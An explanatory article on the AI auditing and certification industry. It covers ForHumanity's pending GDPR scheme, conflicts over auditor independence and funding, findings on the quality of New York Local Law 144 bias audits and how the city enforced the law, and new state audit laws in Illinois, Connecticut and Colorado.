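ForHumanity has submitted a certification scheme for AI systems under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, gives an opinion on such schemes before the competent authorities issue them, according to its *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*.

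Carrier told AI Data & Analytics Network in about 2024 that the board was reviewing the scheme and that approval might come in 6 to 12 months. When he spoke on Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, apparently some time later, ForHumanity was still waiting. Its website still included the words "if approved" in August 2026. EDPB's *Certification* page lists the board's opinions from December 2024 to April 2026, and none of them concerns ForHumanity. The scheme is also missing from the map in CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), which the French regulator drew up in January.

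The British version is no further along. ForHumanity's *UK GDPR* page lists it as submitted to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, and "in progress".

No company is publicly known to hold a GDPR certificate based on ForHumanity's criteria. The certificates ForHumanity advertises go to individuals who pass its exams. Companies can still use the criteria voluntarily, and Carrier says many groups license them, but neither use nor licensing amounts to a regulator's approval.

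Other schemes have gained approval. Luxembourg's regulator, CNPD (2026), accredited HACA Partners in February to issue certificates across the European Economic Area under Europrivacy, a general data protection scheme. It had given EY PFS Solutions the same approval in October 2025. Data protection certification therefore already separates the criteria writer, certification body and regulator, as ForHumanity proposes for AI, though it uses another organisation's criteria.

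### Can a checklist deal with ethics?

Carrier argues that binary criteria let an auditor state with certainty whether a company complied, whereas O'Neil thinks context matters too much for a universal checklist. Carrier partly agrees, saying in the interview with AI Data & Analytics Network that differences in use and context create "grey areas".

ForHumanity handles many of these by setting rules for how a company decides, while leaving the decision itself to the company. Suppose that hiring software gradually changes its behaviour as new data come in. No law sets a limit on this change, so Carrier calls choosing one an "instance of ethical choice". An ethics committee advises on the choice under the company's own written code. The company must record the trade-offs and the debate, document any remaining risk and show that it carried out the decision.

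ForHumanity also wants companies to publish many of the required documents, so that outsiders can criticise them. On Pondering AI, Carrier compared the disclosure of remaining risks to the list of side effects in American drug advertisements.

An auditor can check whether a company took these steps. This check is useful because a company that has never discussed the problem will fail it. But two companies could choose very different limits and both comply, so the certificate would let people compare their procedures without showing that their systems were equally safe.

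The ethics committee also works for the company. Carrier thinks its members should advise in confidence and leave quietly if they cannot accept the outcome. He criticised the ethics board of Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, for quitting over a plan to put Tasers on drones. A committee that followed his advice would be unlikely to warn the public. ForHumanity also lets a designated officer take on the duties instead of a committee if the company discloses the added risk.

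Certificates may also be hard to compare between countries. ForHumanity says it upholds gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that does not share the principle. It says its fixed requirements include disclosure, independence and ethical oversight. But these do not specify whom a system must treat equally.

All this only partly answers O'Neil. ForHumanity expects a company's risk committee to consider feedback from different stakeholders, but the company decides what to do with it. In the video interview example, the committee could record that applicants with speech impairments may do badly, accept that risk and satisfy the rules on documenting decisions. Other criteria or disability law might still prevent the company from accepting that risk. The decision record alone would not show whether the company had treated those applicants acceptably.

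The two approaches can be combined. BABL AI already requires a risk assessment, and an Ethical Matrix could supply much of it. The auditor could then check that the company had identified the affected groups, scored the risks and justified its priorities. O'Neil's objection would still apply if the company had overlooked a group and nobody familiar with the setting noticed.

### What software can do

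Companies need a lot of records for these audits, and the governance platforms of Holistic AI and Credo AI help keep them. In an engagement like Harver's, such software would help the client prepare its evidence, but the auditor would still have to decide whether to believe that evidence.

For a New York bias audit, such as those Holistic AI sells, the main input is a record for each applicant with sex, race or ethnicity, and a score or outcome. The output is a table of group sizes, rates and impact ratios. Compliance records like those of Credo AI's customers also need written evidence, such as a committee's minutes or a risk assessment. Measured against BABL AI's criteria, the work divides roughly like this:

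| Task | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outcomes | Calculate rates, ratios and statistical significance | Which outcome counts as "selected", given how recruiters use the tool |
| Check the data | Count missing records and find very small groups | Whether the remaining applicants are representative |
| Show governance | Store a committee's duties and minutes | Whether the committee can really change the product |
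| Assess risks | Keep a list of risks, scores and safeguards | Which harms belong on the list and how serious they are |

With Harver's data, a program could quickly calculate the women's ratio of 0.992 and count the 317,513 applicants whose race was unknown. Someone would still have to find out why so much race data was missing and whether the missing data distorted the results.

A platform can also make a company look better prepared than it is if it marks a requirement complete once someone uploads a document. The document might be a high-level policy that ForHumanity's auditors would reject. ForHumanity licenses its criteria to software makers and lets advisers use "compliance-in-a-box" products, but only a certification body with trained auditors may issue the certificate.

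## Who pays, what independence means and what the record shows

In most of this work, the company that runs or sells an AI system also pays the people who examine it. In *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, an interview from ORCAA's early years, AlgorithmWatch asked O'Neil why a certifier would ever go against its clients' wishes. She answered that this was hard, and that "part of the problem is the client pays". She also said that her clients tended to have thoughtful algorithms, while the makers of the really destructive ones would never hire her. If she is right, voluntary audits make the field look better than it is, even if every auditor is honest.

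### Where the money comes from

| Organisation | Main sources of income | Conflict this can create | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | Audits, consulting, training, work on lawsuits | It may have to judge controls it helped design | O'Neil favours publishing audit methods and results |
| BABL AI | Audit fees, consulting, courses for auditors | It may want to keep a client that returns every year | ISAE 3000 requires independence |
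| Holistic AI | Software, bias audits | It may audit a company that also buys its platform | It now notes that a third party may need to sign off |
| Credo AI | Software | Its customers want to look compliant | An outside auditor can check the records |
| Eticas | Audits, compliance software | Its software may produce figures that it later audits; campaign partners may want a damning result | Its foundation publishes the data from community-led audits |
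| ForHumanity | Licences for its criteria | It gains if more companies need audits, which it wants to make mandatory | It neither audits nor advises |

The overlap between auditing and advice is clearest at ORCAA, whose website offered both in 2024. With a Duke University institute, it offered to prepare compliance reports for makers of health software, or to give an "independent expert review" of reports the makers had drafted themselves. Each service is reasonable on its own, but a consultant who helped a client choose its redlines has a reason to judge them adequate in a later audit. ORCAA's list of services included no rule against selling both to the same client.

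Even an auditor that gives no advice can also become too comfortable with a client. Brown tells vendors that New York's yearly requirement makes the relationship with an auditor "an ongoing compliance partnership". An auditor that returns every year knows the system better, but also has more income to lose by giving an unfavorable opinion.

Eticas now also builds software for the companies that auditors examine. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe ITACA_144, a tool Eticas built to help employers comply with the New York law. They first studied audits that other companies had published, and also criticise the law's limits.

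Holistic AI, by contrast, used to describe itself as conducting independent audits, and it published audits of hiring tools from the vendors Bryq and Paradox in both 2023 and 2024. It now says that it supports audits and warns that a third party may need to sign off. This more modest description suits a software company better. A customer may reasonably want one supplier to calculate its impact ratios all year, but that supplier is then badly placed to certify them.

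Credo AI sells a platform rather than audits, so a New York employer that uses it still needs an outside auditor.

### Three tests of independence

Under the final rule from New York City's DCWP, an independent auditor must be able to judge impartially and must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule does not mention audit fees.

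BABL AI considers an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company it audits, or if it takes a fee under strict safeguards. Eticas's adversarial audits would meet the first condition, though its partners, such as the Taxi Project, may still want a particular answer. BABL AI's own work for vendors depends on the second.

Brown defines an independent auditor as a third party with no financial or organisational relationship "to the AI system being evaluated". This wording would still let the system's owner pay the auditor. But Brown warns that an audit will face "credibility challenges" in any regulatory inquiry if the auditor has a consulting relationship with the vendor.

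ForHumanity goes further and bars a client's adviser from auditing that client at all. Suppose a consultancy helps an employer set a redline of 0.80 for its video-scoring software in January, then audits the software in June. ForHumanity would forbid the audit, and Brown would expect a regulator to doubt the audit. In New York, the consultancy's independence would depend on whether setting a redline counts as helping to use or develop the tool, which is unclear from the rule. If the consultancy had only given the employer's staff a general course on AI risk, it would probably count as independent there.

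Even ForHumanity's separation leaves the fee in place, as in financial auditing, where the audited company also pays the auditor.

The specialists' ties to each other also complicate the question of independence. BABL AI has cited ForHumanity's definition of independence in its audit opinions, and its chief executive, Brown, has been a ForHumanity fellow. An outsider reading those opinions might mistake the definition for a regulator's standard, but ForHumanity is a private group.

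BABL AI can fairly reply that someone has to write the first definitions, and that the people who care enough to do so are likely to know each other. Its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), an opinion on Harver, openly notes that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms, and so names the ones it used. Selling both consulting and audits also doesn't breach Brown's standard unless the same client buys both. Unlike accounting, the field has no outside regulator that checks whether auditors follow these rules.

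### What the published audits show

The best evidence on the results is in *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), who collected every New York bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

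They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, a competitor outside the six, each produced 20% of the reports (about nine each), and BABL AI produced 16% (about seven). Two of the six organisations are therefore important suppliers, but in a very small market. These shares do not measure revenue or the number of employers served, since one vendor's audit can cover many customers.

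Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law. An earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues pointed out that employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their software that outsiders cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the rules.

Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Almost all 13 came from the same auditor as the year before, which fits Brown's description of a lasting partnership.

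In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Wright's team had found that 96% of the 386 ratios in an earlier, smaller collection were above 0.80, but that figure counts individual ratios, not audits. An audit contains many ratios and falls in the 53% if even one is below 0.80.

**Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if every applicant with missing data belonged to it:

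lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

Harver's 2025 audit, which is too recent for the study, shows how much missing race data can matter. About 8,150 of its 15,030 Hispanic or Latino applicants met the cutoff, but Harver did not know the race of another 317,513 people. The group's true selection rate could therefore be anywhere between 2% and 98%. Dividing that by the highest published rate, 59%, gives an impact ratio between 0.04 and 1.66, compared with the published ratio of 0.918.

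The 317,513 people were surely not all Hispanic, and Gerchick and colleagues accept that their assumption is unlikely to hold. Under that assumption, 70% of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.80. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure is more believable, but it is also based on a guess, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate of applicants with missing data, which would help to narrow the range.

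**Test data.** Most reports used records from real hiring, but 16% used test data. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In BABL AI's audit of HackerRank's image analysis software, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. The software may have treated the groups equally, but Gerchick and colleagues question whether either kind of result is related to how a tool affects real applicants.

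Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of HireVue tools. DCI did all of these audits, and they seemed to share the same underlying analysis. This may be legal, since New York's rules allow auditors to pool data from different employers, but a JetBlue applicant could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

The researchers criticize BABL AI in particular for giving "passed" verdicts to software from Eightfold, a hiring-technology vendor, although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They could not find any published BABL AI audit with a failing verdict.

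This record of unbroken passes looks bad, but it is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The sample included only about seven BABL AI reports, and companies can supply missing evidence and justify low ratios. A company that expected to fail might also stop the audit, or stop using the tool, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell from the passes alone whether an auditor is careful and has well-prepared clients or never fails anybody.

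### How New York City checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

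Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells such audits, but the law firm DLA Piper gives the same totals. Neither says how many of the 17 were about independence or which auditors were involved. The violations are only "potential" because the Comptroller does not enforce the law.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. So the city and the state were both checking companies that had at least tried to comply, since an employer that used an unaudited tool and posted nothing would not have been on the lists.

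Complaints were also unlikely to expose such an employer. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP also reviewed the audits without using its formal investigation workbook or consulting the city's technology office, though both were available.

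DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of the tools.

Accounts differ on how much enforcement will change. Brown tells prospective clients that DCWP has signalled "a more proactive enforcement posture" and will use federal discrimination and consumer complaints as leads. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Both firms would benefit from stricter enforcement, so Timko and Schmidt's account, which goes against their firm's interest, deserves more weight.

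### Who still wants an audit

Weak enforcement matters to auditors because many clients hire them out of fear of legal trouble. On the Super Data Science Podcast in July 2026, O'Neil said that ORCAA's private clients, usually companies worried about regulators or lawsuits, "disappeared" after Donald Trump's re-election. Federal agencies also stopped working with ORCAA, leaving law firms and state attorneys general as its clients.

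After TikTok's representatives asked O'Neil for the third time to help defend the company against claims that it had harmed young women, she refused and realised she would rather work for the plaintiffs. People who sue a technology company can rarely afford ORCAA's rates, so she founded OCEAN, the ORCAA Collaborative Expert Assistance Network, to offer their lawyers free data analysis.

A woman who suspects that an employer rejected her because of biased software will find this hard to prove, because the employer may have had a good reason. But if her lawyers can get the records of all applicants, a statistician can show whether the software disadvantaged women as a group and estimate what the employer owes them. OCEAN tells lawyers which data to ask for and then analyses it.

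A lawsuit can therefore give an analyst better access than a cooperative client or an adversarial audit. O'Neil saw this in an early case for the Illinois Attorney General against a payday lender. The company's employees claimed on the stand to have forgotten how the business worked, but O'Neil had its data. She showed that compulsory fake insurance had pushed the effective annual interest rate above 500%, when the state's limit was about 36%. The judge ordered the lender to repay its customers.

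Court work has its own drawbacks. O'Neil says the lending case is one of the few she may discuss, so other companies and regulators learn little from the rest. Her measure of harm in that case fell out of use after the case ended, though she had hoped it would become a regular reporting requirement. OCEAN also works for one side, although in court the other side can at least bring its own expert. OCEAN depends on foundations for money, and O'Neil finds raising it harder than offering lawyers free work.

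In April 2026, Brown described a healthier market, in which large companies increasingly ask hiring-tool vendors for audit documents before they buy, even where no law requires an audit. O'Neil's account is easier to believe, because she was admitting to a loss of business, whereas Brown sells audits and gives no figures. But both could be right, because ORCAA's clients were afraid of the government, and that fear can vanish after an election. A vendor that needs an audit to win a contract will need one whoever is president, though the drawback is that it mainly needs a report that satisfies a purchasing department.

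### What the new laws require

O'Neil hopes new laws will bring clients back. She told the podcast that Illinois had just passed a law requiring audits of AI systems and that Connecticut had passed one too. Neither law will bring much work to auditors of hiring software.

The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which an engrossed version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously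 injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The Act also requires auditors to be independent and suitably experienced, and gives them access to the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). These are useful precedents, but these audits require expertise in weapons and cyberattacks more than in impact ratios. Illinois has separate rules for hiring, in force since January 2026. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), they require that people be notified about the use of AI and ban using it to discriminate.

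Connecticut's hiring provisions, part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), take effect in stages between October 2026 and October 2027. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* confirms that employers do not need a bias audit. But when someone brings a discrimination claim, the court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and what it did about the results.

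BABL AI argues that this could encourage better testing than New York's fixed checklist, because an opposing lawyer will look for flaws in the testing. That is plausible, but BABL AI also tells employers that the absence of testing counts as evidence in both Connecticut and California. Of the two passages it quotes, only California's mentions "the lack of evidence" of testing, so a Connecticut employer may run less risk by not testing than BABL AI suggests.

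Connecticut will also start a pilot programme in July 2027, in which the state may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models. Applicants will need policies on conflicts of interest, among other things. A developer could use the verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license the organisations that audit the largest developers.

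Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. According to BABL AI, it requires transparency and notices but no audit. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires an assessment before anyone puts it into use, but the company may carry out that assessment itself, as Brown acknowledged in April.
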